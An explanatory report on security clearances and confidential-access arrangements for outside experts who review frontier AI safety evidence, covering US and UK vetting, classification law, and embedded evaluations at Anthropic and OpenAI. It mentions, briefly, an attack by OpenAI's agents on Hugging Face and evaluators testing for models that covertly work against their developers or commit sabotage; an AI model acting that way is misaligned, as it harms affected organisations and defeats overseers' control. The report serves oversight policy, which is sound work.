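# Security clearances for outside experts who review frontier AI safety evidence

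## What a security clearance is and why it is proposed for AI safety reviewers

A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information, which it has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. Each clearance has a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and makes the holder eligible for access but does not grant it automatically. Governments built their clearance systems for officials, soldiers and defence contractors. Some policymakers and researchers now want to use them for outside experts who check whether frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are safe.

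Clearances are proposed because much of the evidence for AI developers' safety claims is confidential. A developer might claim, for example, that its model cannot help an amateur build a weapon, or that its safeguards will stop misuse. An outside reviewer, who examines the evidence without working for the developer, has to see enough of it to test the claim and must not leak it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 executives of six large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary. For now, reviewers mostly get access by signing a contract with the developer. A clearance would add a government's judgement of the reviewer.

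### What reviewers need to see

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps what could go wrong with each kind of access. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The paper describes its severity ratings as indicative because some of the threats are still hypothetical. Most of the harms below come from this paper, but those for risk reports and incident records are inferred from what such documents contain.

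| Safety evidence | What a leak could do |
|---|---|
| Test results and threat models | Show attackers the model's known weaknesses and defences, and show rivals where its capabilities are heading |
| Internal risk reports and incident records | Show where monitoring failed and how staff responded, and expose the company to lawsuits |
| Safeguard designs, including filters and the standing instructions given to a model | Help attackers write inputs that get round the safeguards |
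| Training data and methods | Help a rival or a state build a similar model, or help a saboteur corrupt the training data |
| Permission to query the model, sometimes with safeguards off | Spread working jailbreaks, or let someone train an imitation on the answers |
| Permission to read the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system | Let a thief run an exact copy |
| Permission to alter the model | Let an intruder strip out safeguards or plant a hidden backdoor |

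Hurel and colleagues rate permission to alter the model as the riskiest access overall and put queries and test results at the low end, but they rate the danger of accidental exposure as high for test results. In one leak they describe, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. They blame human and technical error and weak protections, so vetting the researchers better would have addressed only part of the failure.

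Reviewers are also asking for more access than they used to get. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue unintended goals, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught incidents that arose earlier in development, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Apollo wants embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside a developer with access equivalent to an employee's. They would check whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo is moving into this role, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument applies to any reviewer who examines the company's conduct as well as its model, and this broader access increases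 the number of secrets an outsider could leak.

### One applicant's path through the US system

Suppose an American researcher works at a nonprofit that tests AI models for hacking skills, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, wants her help with a classified test. The unit was renamed in October 2026, and its acronym became CAISSI.

An outside reviewer cannot apply for a clearance herself. A sponsor, which can be a government body or a cleared contractor acting for it, has to request one and show that her work requires it. If she works for a nonprofit that will hold classified material on its own premises, the nonprofit will need a facility clearance too. Being an outsider does not in principle disqualify her. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 or SEAD 4, expressly cover experts, consultants and grantees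 as well as employees. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, acting as head of clearance policy.

The directive applies only to people who require access to classified information or who hold a "sensitive position". A sensitive position is one in or supporting a federal agency where the holder could materially harm national security. A reviewer working for CAISI might hold such a position without seeing classified information. A reviewer hired by a developer to read the developer's own secrets meets neither condition.

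Next she fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The government has begun replacing its three vetting forms with a single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. The Performance Accountability Council oversees vetting reform across federal agencies. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reported just over 300 of the new forms in the spring quarter of 2026.

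The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency usually conducts the background investigation that follows. Investigators compare the applicant's answers with police, credit and employment records. For higher-level clearances, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. A preliminary check of the most informative records can let an applicant start work sooner, but the whole process commonly takes months.

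Adjudication is the decision itself. Trained officials weigh the findings under 13 guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, criminal conduct and sexual behaviour
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

Officials must judge the "whole person", including favourable facts, and consider how serious and how recent any misconduct was. But the burden is on the applicant. They may approve her only if access is clearly consistent with the national interest, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". Concerns under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal.

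For an AI researcher, the foreign influence guideline is likely to matter most. A foreign colleague or relative counts against her if the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation, and a large financial interest in a foreign business may also count against her. Officials can set the concern aside after considering the country and the nature of the relationship. A clearance is evidence that she can be trusted with secrets, but none of the 13 guidelines covers her skill at testing models or her independence from the company she reviews, so someone else has to assess both. NPR reports that evaluators face potential conflicts of interest with the developers they assess.

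Once approved, the reviewer signs the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, Standard Form 312. She promises the US government that, for life unless it releases her, she will not give classified information to anyone not authorised to receive it. The form includes a warning about the criminal laws that apply and lets the government claim any money she earns from an unauthorised disclosure. It covers only the government's classified information, so a developer that wants to protect its trade secrets needs a separate agreement with her.

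She then has to show that she needs particular information for an official task. This requirement, called need to know, is decided separately. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, makes access depend on eligibility, a signed agreement and need to know. A researcher cleared to Top Secret for a cyber test has no right to look at a biological one. Hurel and colleagues recommend applying need to know to developers' private files, which companies can do without clearances.

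Vetting continues after a reviewer starts work. Until recently the government reinvestigated clearance holders at intervals of several years. At the end of June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency stopped offering those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. It now enrols people in continuous vetting, which automatically checks criminal, financial and other records and sends an alert when something changes. An alert prompts further investigation, and adjudicators consider whether she reported the matter herself and answered truthfully. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" that quarter because delays in improving continuous vetting were limiting its effectiveness.

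### Levels in the United States and the United Kingdom

Under Executive Order 13526, officials classify information by the damage they could reasonably expect its release to cause. They mark it Secret if that would be "serious damage" to national security and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave damage". Confidential is the level below Secret.

Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence, usually about sources and methods, that agencies keep in separate compartments. It is not a level above Top Secret. A person needs eligibility for it, approval for each compartment and a further nondisclosure agreement. The same 13 guidelines apply to all of this material, but higher levels require deeper investigations. The Energy Department, which controls nuclear weapons information, issues its own access authorisations, but its *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified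 Matter* adopts the same national standards. A reviewer testing whether a model gives away weapon designs could therefore have to complete a second agency's paperwork.

The UK system has three main levels of national security vetting.

| UK level | What it is for | Nearest US equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work close to public figures, at certain sensitive sites, or with information useful to terrorists | None; closest to a background check for a position of trust |
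| Security Check (SC) | Regular, unsupervised access to Secret material and occasional supervised access to Top Secret | Secret clearance |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material | Top Secret clearance, often with eligibility for compartmented information |

UK and US clearance levels match only roughly. A Counter-Terrorist Check does not give access to Secret files, so calling a reviewer who holds one "cleared" would mislead an American reader. Someone with Security Check (SC) clearance may see some Top Secret material under supervision, which a US Secret clearance does not allow. Developed Vetting involves a long personal interview and a close review of finances, but it does not by itself equal US Top Secret clearance with compartmented access, because compartmented intelligence requires separate approval in the UK too.

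### The case for clearances

The best argument for clearances is that governments already have a system for vetting people. Agencies across the US executive branch use one set of criteria, and a small nonprofit could not build anything comparable. Adjudicators can also use classified counterintelligence reports about an applicant, which no private vetting firm sees. These reports matter if the likely thief is a foreign state, and Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups among the main threats for nearly every kind of deliberate attack they describe.

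Criminal penalties are a second advantage, though a smaller one than it first appears. Under the Espionage Act, a person who discloses national defence information without authority can face up to ten years in prison for each offence, while breach of an ordinary confidentiality contract leads to a civil claim. But stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime, and US prosecutors brought such charges, along with economic espionage charges, against a former Google employee in 2025. Clearance law therefore adds the most protection against reviewers who are careless or who leak on principle without anyone profiting, and it protects only the government's secrets.

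The third advantage of a clearance is access to what the government knows, which no contract can replace. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers for access to them for up to 30 days before wider release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials do not plan to publish the details. An uncleared reviewer can run her own hacking tests on such a model but cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials applied it correctly.

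Clearances might also reassure developers. Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which companies restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators then lack the information to do their work. A credential that several companies recognised could ease this stalemate, and reviewers would not have to prove themselves to each company separately. There is no evidence yet that developers would show cleared reviewers more files. Companies also fear accidents and stolen passwords, which vetting does little to prevent.

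### Who has proposed them

Proposals differ over who would hold the clearance. Hurel and colleagues come closest to a scheme for independent reviewers. One of their controls against the misuse of dangerous capabilities is tiered access "depending on clearance or scope of evaluation", which the developer would be responsible for. They do not specify a government clearance, and private screening could serve the same purpose.

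In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, independent bodies that work mainly for government sponsors, as third-party assessors. These centres already work with classified material, have secure facilities and technical staff, and take no money from the developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

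In *send them in*, the policy writer Anton Leicht instead suggests turning some existing evaluation organisations into such centres, which would give them more leeway in national security matters. He also warns that too large a role for security agencies would concentrate power away from democratic oversight, so he wants outside organisations to do the embedding.

Others cite the lack of clearances as a reason to keep reviews inside government. Representative Josh Gottheimer said in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a covered model before release. Clearing more outside experts would address his point about clearances, but the lack of capacity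 is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimated that specialised safety evaluation organisations, including government institutes, probably employ only a few hundred people who focus on frontier AI.

The case for clearances therefore depends on three questions:

- Do clearances fit the material? Most safety evidence belongs to companies, and a clearance governs access to what a government has classified.
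- Can the right people get them? The pool of experts is small and international, and each one needs a sponsor.
- Do they prevent leaks, including the accidental ones?

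## How outside reviewers get confidential access without a clearance

Private agreements already let outside reviewers read frontier developers' confidential files, and since October 2026 they have let some reviewers work inside the companies. The reviewer's organisation checks its own staff and secures its own computers, while the developer decides what to show and writes confidentiality terms into a contract. A clearance would be useful only if it improved on these arrangements.

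The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has not changed how outside reviewers get access. Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the accord when they announce outside evaluators. But each company chooses its own evaluators, which experts see as a threat to independence, and negotiates its own terms.

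### How METR protects developers' secrets

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its published description of its confidentiality measures as of 17 February 2026, METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". It starts document and chat channel names with the level so that nobody has to remember it.

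METR's tightest rules cover unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its answers. METR gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even with colleagues who know which model it refers to. Each evaluation team also works on a secret copy of METR's testing code that other staff cannot open.

New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on a room-booking screen or a bet on a public prediction market. Even confirming that METR has no access to one model can let a listener work out which models it does have access to. Staff log slips and near misses and review them afterwards.

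METR's technical controls limit what a thief or a dishonest employee could take. Staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials and can reach most services only from approved devices. METR restricts which programs run on its computers, and its monitoring software escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. Outside specialists advise on security, and METR runs tests and audits at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor examines the design of controls on a given date but not how well they work over time.

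METR says much less about how it vets people. It conducts background and reference checks during hiring but does not say what they cover or whether it repeats them. Most of its effort goes into preventing accidents and limiting how much any one person knows, which fits the danger of accidental exposure on Hurel and colleagues' risk map. A clearance investigation instead spends months on the applicant's character and does not cover details such as meeting titles. METR does not say how many slips it has logged, so outsiders cannot measure how well its system works.

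### Anthropic's three tiers

Until recently, a developer could usually decide what a reviewer published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

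Anthropic announced a different arrangement on 15 October 2026. It is building three tiers of access. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes them.

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations; SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
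| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR does not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

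Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR had already done something similar when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and published an assessment of the company's redactions (METR, 2026). Reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can still publish damaging findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and found, among other faults, that a survey of how staff used the model was weak evidence about overall risk.

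The terms still depend on bargaining. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. A less well-known reviewer might not get the same result.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company keeps evidence confidential. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. Independence is harder to judge for Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic has also engaged. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it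 and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and conceded that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, they can use copies of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to some of the researchers responsible.

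| Assessor | Task | Disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitor and debug training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
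| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Judge the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal |

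Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions of access. OpenAI must approve each participating Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It supplies the devices, workspace and computing power but pays no fee. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and the agreement bars results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can appeal a refusal or a redaction to OpenAI's executives and to that committee. It can also tell the public what access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

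Apollo has a similar right to explain its conditions and limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. Its access to employees is more restricted than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must tell OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Under the disclosure terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

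Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees about its own pilot, saying its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to OpenAI's own footnote acknowledging that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the pilots as voluntary steps with credible partners. He thought they plausibly met the White House Accord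 but not Altman's pledge, and he compared Goodfire's role to contract work.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Giving the assessors clearances would remove few of these restrictions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable. A clearance could ease the worry about security, but it would not make a file easier to share, stop a company guarding its designs from outsiders or give a reviewer more time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the three outside researchers who investigated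 first got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality disputes also affect the employees who deal with reviewers. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling "sensitive information" outside company procedures. An AFP report in The Standard said the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Press reports named the three as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

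The researchers published a letter about their dismissal the following week. They said they were not the source of a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model and argued that the abrupt firings could discourage other employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI answered that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (Geo News, *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, 2026), and it denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has the investigation's evidence, so outsiders cannot tell from the two statements which account is right.

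Whichever account is right, the case matters for reviewers because OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment. An employee who is unsure what she may tell an assessor has good reason to say less, and giving the assessor a clearance would not protect her.

### What auditors ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, calls for auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff so they can verify a developer's safety claims. The amount of access would depend on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception by it. According to the paper,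 audits had not yet gone beyond the lowest level, the most advanced developers should soon move to the next one, and the top two were not yet feasible.

The proposed safeguards for secrets are contractual and technical. A company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. AI tools could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Auditors could give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publish a redacted version. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

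One proposal would protect independence by having auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but each of its four assessors has different terms.

Of the paper's eight recommendations, the closest to a clearance scheme is an accreditation programme for auditors, with graded certificates and ways to hold auditors to account. One certificate could satisfy several developers, as a clearance can, and certification could also test an auditor's skill. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit from a larger market for audits, although it notes that not every contributor endorses every claim.

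### Whether any arrangement requires a government clearance

No public document establishes whether outside reviewers need a government clearance. METR's description of its measures and Transluce's list of the terms it accepted do not mention one, and Anthropic's four requirements for evaluators do not include one. But the contracts are not public, and one could contain a vetting clause that neither party has described.

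A general clearance requirement for outside reviewers is unlikely, because a person can't get a clearance just to see a developer's own secrets. A developer could insist on reviewers who already hold one, but that would shrink an already small pool. Some reviewers may hold clearances from earlier jobs or from government testing work, but there is no published evidence that this affects what OpenAI or Anthropic lets them see.

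### What private vetting lacks

A private confidentiality agreement does not carry the criminal penalties that back a clearance, so an evaluator who breaks one mainly risks her job and a lawsuit, unless the leak is also a crime. Her organisation may have more to lose. A group such as METR depends on a few developers for access, and one serious leak could end its access to all of them, so it has a strong reason to police its staff. That pressure matters less to someone who is ready to leave the field and publish what she knows. A statute could make such disclosures a crime without requiring clearances.

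Private employers also can't use the counterintelligence files available to clearance adjudicators. They can still call referees and, with the applicant's consent, usually check criminal and credit records. But METR describes nothing like continuous vetting. METR's monitoring covers accounts and devices, so it could catch an unusual download but not an in-person conversation.

The last gap is classified threat information. SecureBio can check Anthropic's chapter on biological weapons against published science and its own expertise, but not against what intelligence agencies know about the groups trying to build such weapons. METR has the same problem when it decides how to defend its own computers. Agencies can declassify a warning and share it, but the reviewers then see only what the agencies choose to release.

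## Which AI safety evidence a government can classify

US officials usually cannot classify a private company's own files, even when the contents are dangerous. METR, Apollo and other outside reviewers therefore don't need clearances for most of the safety evidence they now read under contract. They do need them when an agency writes the test or supplies secret knowledge for it, as US agencies now do for nuclear and hacking risks.

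### Four conditions for classifying information

The rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, publishes. An official can classify information for the first time only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The official has authority to classify. The president, the vice president, agency heads and certain officials have it, but private companies do not.
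- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

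A record of testing an AI model for chemical weapons risks can easily meet the conditions on subject and damage. But if a developer's staff tested their own model for the company's purposes, the government does not own or control the record, and the staff did not produce it for the government. The order also uses this condition on ownership, control and production to define "information", so the developer's files fall outside the order altogether.

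The developer can therefore show those files to an uncleared reviewer, subject to other laws such as export controls, and can refuse to show them to a reviewer with a Top Secret clearance. The cleared reviewer cannot appeal to need to know. The order defines that as a decision within the executive branch that someone requires classified information for a government function, and checking a company's claims at its invitation is not a government function.

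The position is less clear when the government holds a copy, because the order does not define "control". If a developer lends the NSA an unreleased model, the agency could reasonably argue that it controls its own copy and the notes its staff make. It would be much harder to argue that it controls the copy on the developer's servers. Under the order's definition of "records", an agency's control over a contractor's records depends on the terms of the contract, so the agreement to lend the model would probably matter a great deal.

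Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so they cannot lawfully classify a bad safety result just because it embarrasses the developer or the agency that ran the test. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified.

Outsiders will struggle to enforce these limits because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. Members of the public can request a declassification review, but they have to describe a document they have never seen. People with authorised access can challenge a marking directly and appeal to an interagency panel, so a cleared reviewer could object in a way that an uncleared one could not.

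### Nuclear information that a company produces itself

Nuclear weapons information comes under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act is the basis for a category called Restricted Data and gives the Energy Department authority over it across the government, as the department explained in the Federal Register (2018). Restricted Data concerns the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. To qualify, the information must also be something whose release officials reasonably expect to cause undue risk to the country's defence and security.

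US federal regulations allow the Department of Energy to classify nuclear information as Restricted Data even if a private party generated it without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can do this, and the department must then publish a notice, which can leave out the details. In 2001 the department used this power to classify a laser uranium-enrichment method developed by the Australian company Silex Systems.

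An AI developer could end up holding Restricted Data if its model wrote out a detailed nuclear weapon design during a private test. The regulations presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data and that basic science and general descriptions of how nuclear material is made are not. Before classifying anything new, officials must consider how widely known it is and whether it would help terrorists or hostile states. A model might create a secret by combining public facts into a workable design, but not by repeating textbook physics.

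The courts have never fully settled how far the law can restrict information that private people work out for themselves. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had written without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

People with access to Restricted Data, including reviewers, must not confirm the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in published sources. If someone published a chatbot's answer about weapon design, a physicist with access would break this rule by saying publicly that it was correct.

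### Patents, contracts and controlled unclassified information

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency or another designated agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. The order can apply even if the government doesn't own the invention and didn't pay for it. An applicant who breaks the order can lose the patent rights and go to prison. Even a cleared reviewer would usually need a permit to see the material. But the law applies only to what a developer tries to patent. Companies do not patent risk reports or test results, and they can keep training methods as trade secrets.

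Government contracts are a more likely route to classification, because officials can classify what a developer or testing nonprofit produces for an agency. A contractor or grantee that believes it has created something classifiable must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something new that meets the test. For example, an agency that hired a nonprofit to gather hundreds of working jailbreaks might classify the set, even if each jailbreak was unclassified.

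Controlled unclassified information is a separate label for material that agencies must protect under some other law or policy, such as business secrets that companies hand over. It applies to what agencies hold and what contractors hold for them, but not to a company's own files on its own systems. A reader needs a lawful government purpose but no clearance. If a developer gave CAISI its safeguard designs, CAISI's copy would probably carry this label, and a federal employee who leaked trade secrets from it could face prosecution. Safeguards information, which covers security at nuclear plants, has its own statutory rules.

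### Company material in the UK

The UK classifies government information under an administrative policy with three levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. The policy covers material the government receives from outside partners, but it applies to a developer's files only when the developer shares them with a public body. UK AISI would normally treat a company's confidential test results as at least Official and could add a "Sensitive" marking. The marking applies to the government's copy, so the company can still show the original to an uncleared reviewer.

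The UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for Crown servants and government contractors to make damaging disclosures about defence, international relations and some other subjects, largely regardless of how the information is marked. That offence would not normally apply to a reviewer who works only for a developer. The National Security Act 2023 protects private companies' trade secrets, but only against people who obtain or disclose them for a foreign power. As in the United States, the government can also restrict some private nuclear information and stop the publication of sensitive patent applications.

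### Applying the US rules to six kinds of evidence

In the table, "contract" means a confidentiality agreement with the developer, which must also agree to show the reviewer anything it owns.

| Evidence | Can US officials classify it? | Who decides | What a reviewer must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal risk report | Usually not, except for parts that repeat an agency's classified information | The agency that supplied the information | Contract; clearance for any classified parts |
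| Chemical-weapons test transcripts | Not if the developer ran the test for itself; yes if an agency ran or commissioned it | An authorised official at that agency | Contract for the developer's transcripts; clearance for the agency's if classified |
| Safeguard design | Usually not, except for details taken from classified threat information | The agency that supplied the information | Contract; clearance for any classified details |
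| Model weights | Not the developer's ordinary copy; possibly a version that a contractor trains on classified data; unclear for a copy on loan to an agency | The agency that commissioned or holds the copy | Contract; clearance for any classified version |
| Nuclear-risk test questions | Yes if they contain Restricted Data, even if a private party wrote them | The Energy Department; only its Secretary or Deputy Secretary for privately generated information | Access authorisation for Restricted Data; contract for a developer's unclassified questions |
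| Result on a government cyber benchmark | Yes | The NSA or another agency responsible for the benchmark | Clearance at the marked level, unless the agency releases an unclassified result |

### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409*, published in June 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting White House officials and CISA. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guaranteed right to see its own model's result.

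Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer also helps choose the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model after a government review of up to 30 days. The order calls for protections against leaks, insider threats and theft of intellectual property during the review. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), agencies would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. The framework excludes open models.

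The order also says that section 3 must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The government can still use other laws to pressure AI companies. As an example, De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) cites a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order while officials were developing the framework. De Mooy thinks AI companies probably complied with the government's requests because resisting would have been worse for them.

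Participation may also expose more company material to classification. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers could face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of adversarial testing. Agencies could classify their own analysis of the answers and might claim control over the documents they receive.

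### How a private model gets a classified score

Suppose the NSA writes a set of hacking tasks that draw on software weaknesses only it knows about. The score of a private model could become classified in four steps:

1. An authorised official classifies the tasks and the threshold.
2. The developer lends the NSA an unreleased model, and government staff run it on the tasks.
3. Staff write down the score. Because they produced it for the government, it can meet the ownership condition even though the model belongs to the developer.
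4. If the score reveals classified details, or the agency's written classification guide lists scores as secret, staff mark the result to match. This is called derivative classification, and the person applying the marking does not need authority to classify new information.

There are good reasons to protect some scores. An attacker could learn from a list of failed tasks which weaknesses the government knows about, and could infer the threshold from repeated results near it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but warns that developers without clearances may not learn their own models' results. Semafor's columnist is less worried, arguing that a government would want to keep knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities private anyway.

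Classifying a government's score for a model's hacking ability does not classify the model, so the developer and its outside reviewers can still publish the results of their own hacking tests. A cleared reviewer who has seen the government's score can compare it with her own findings, but her report must carry the same classification marking if it repeats the score.

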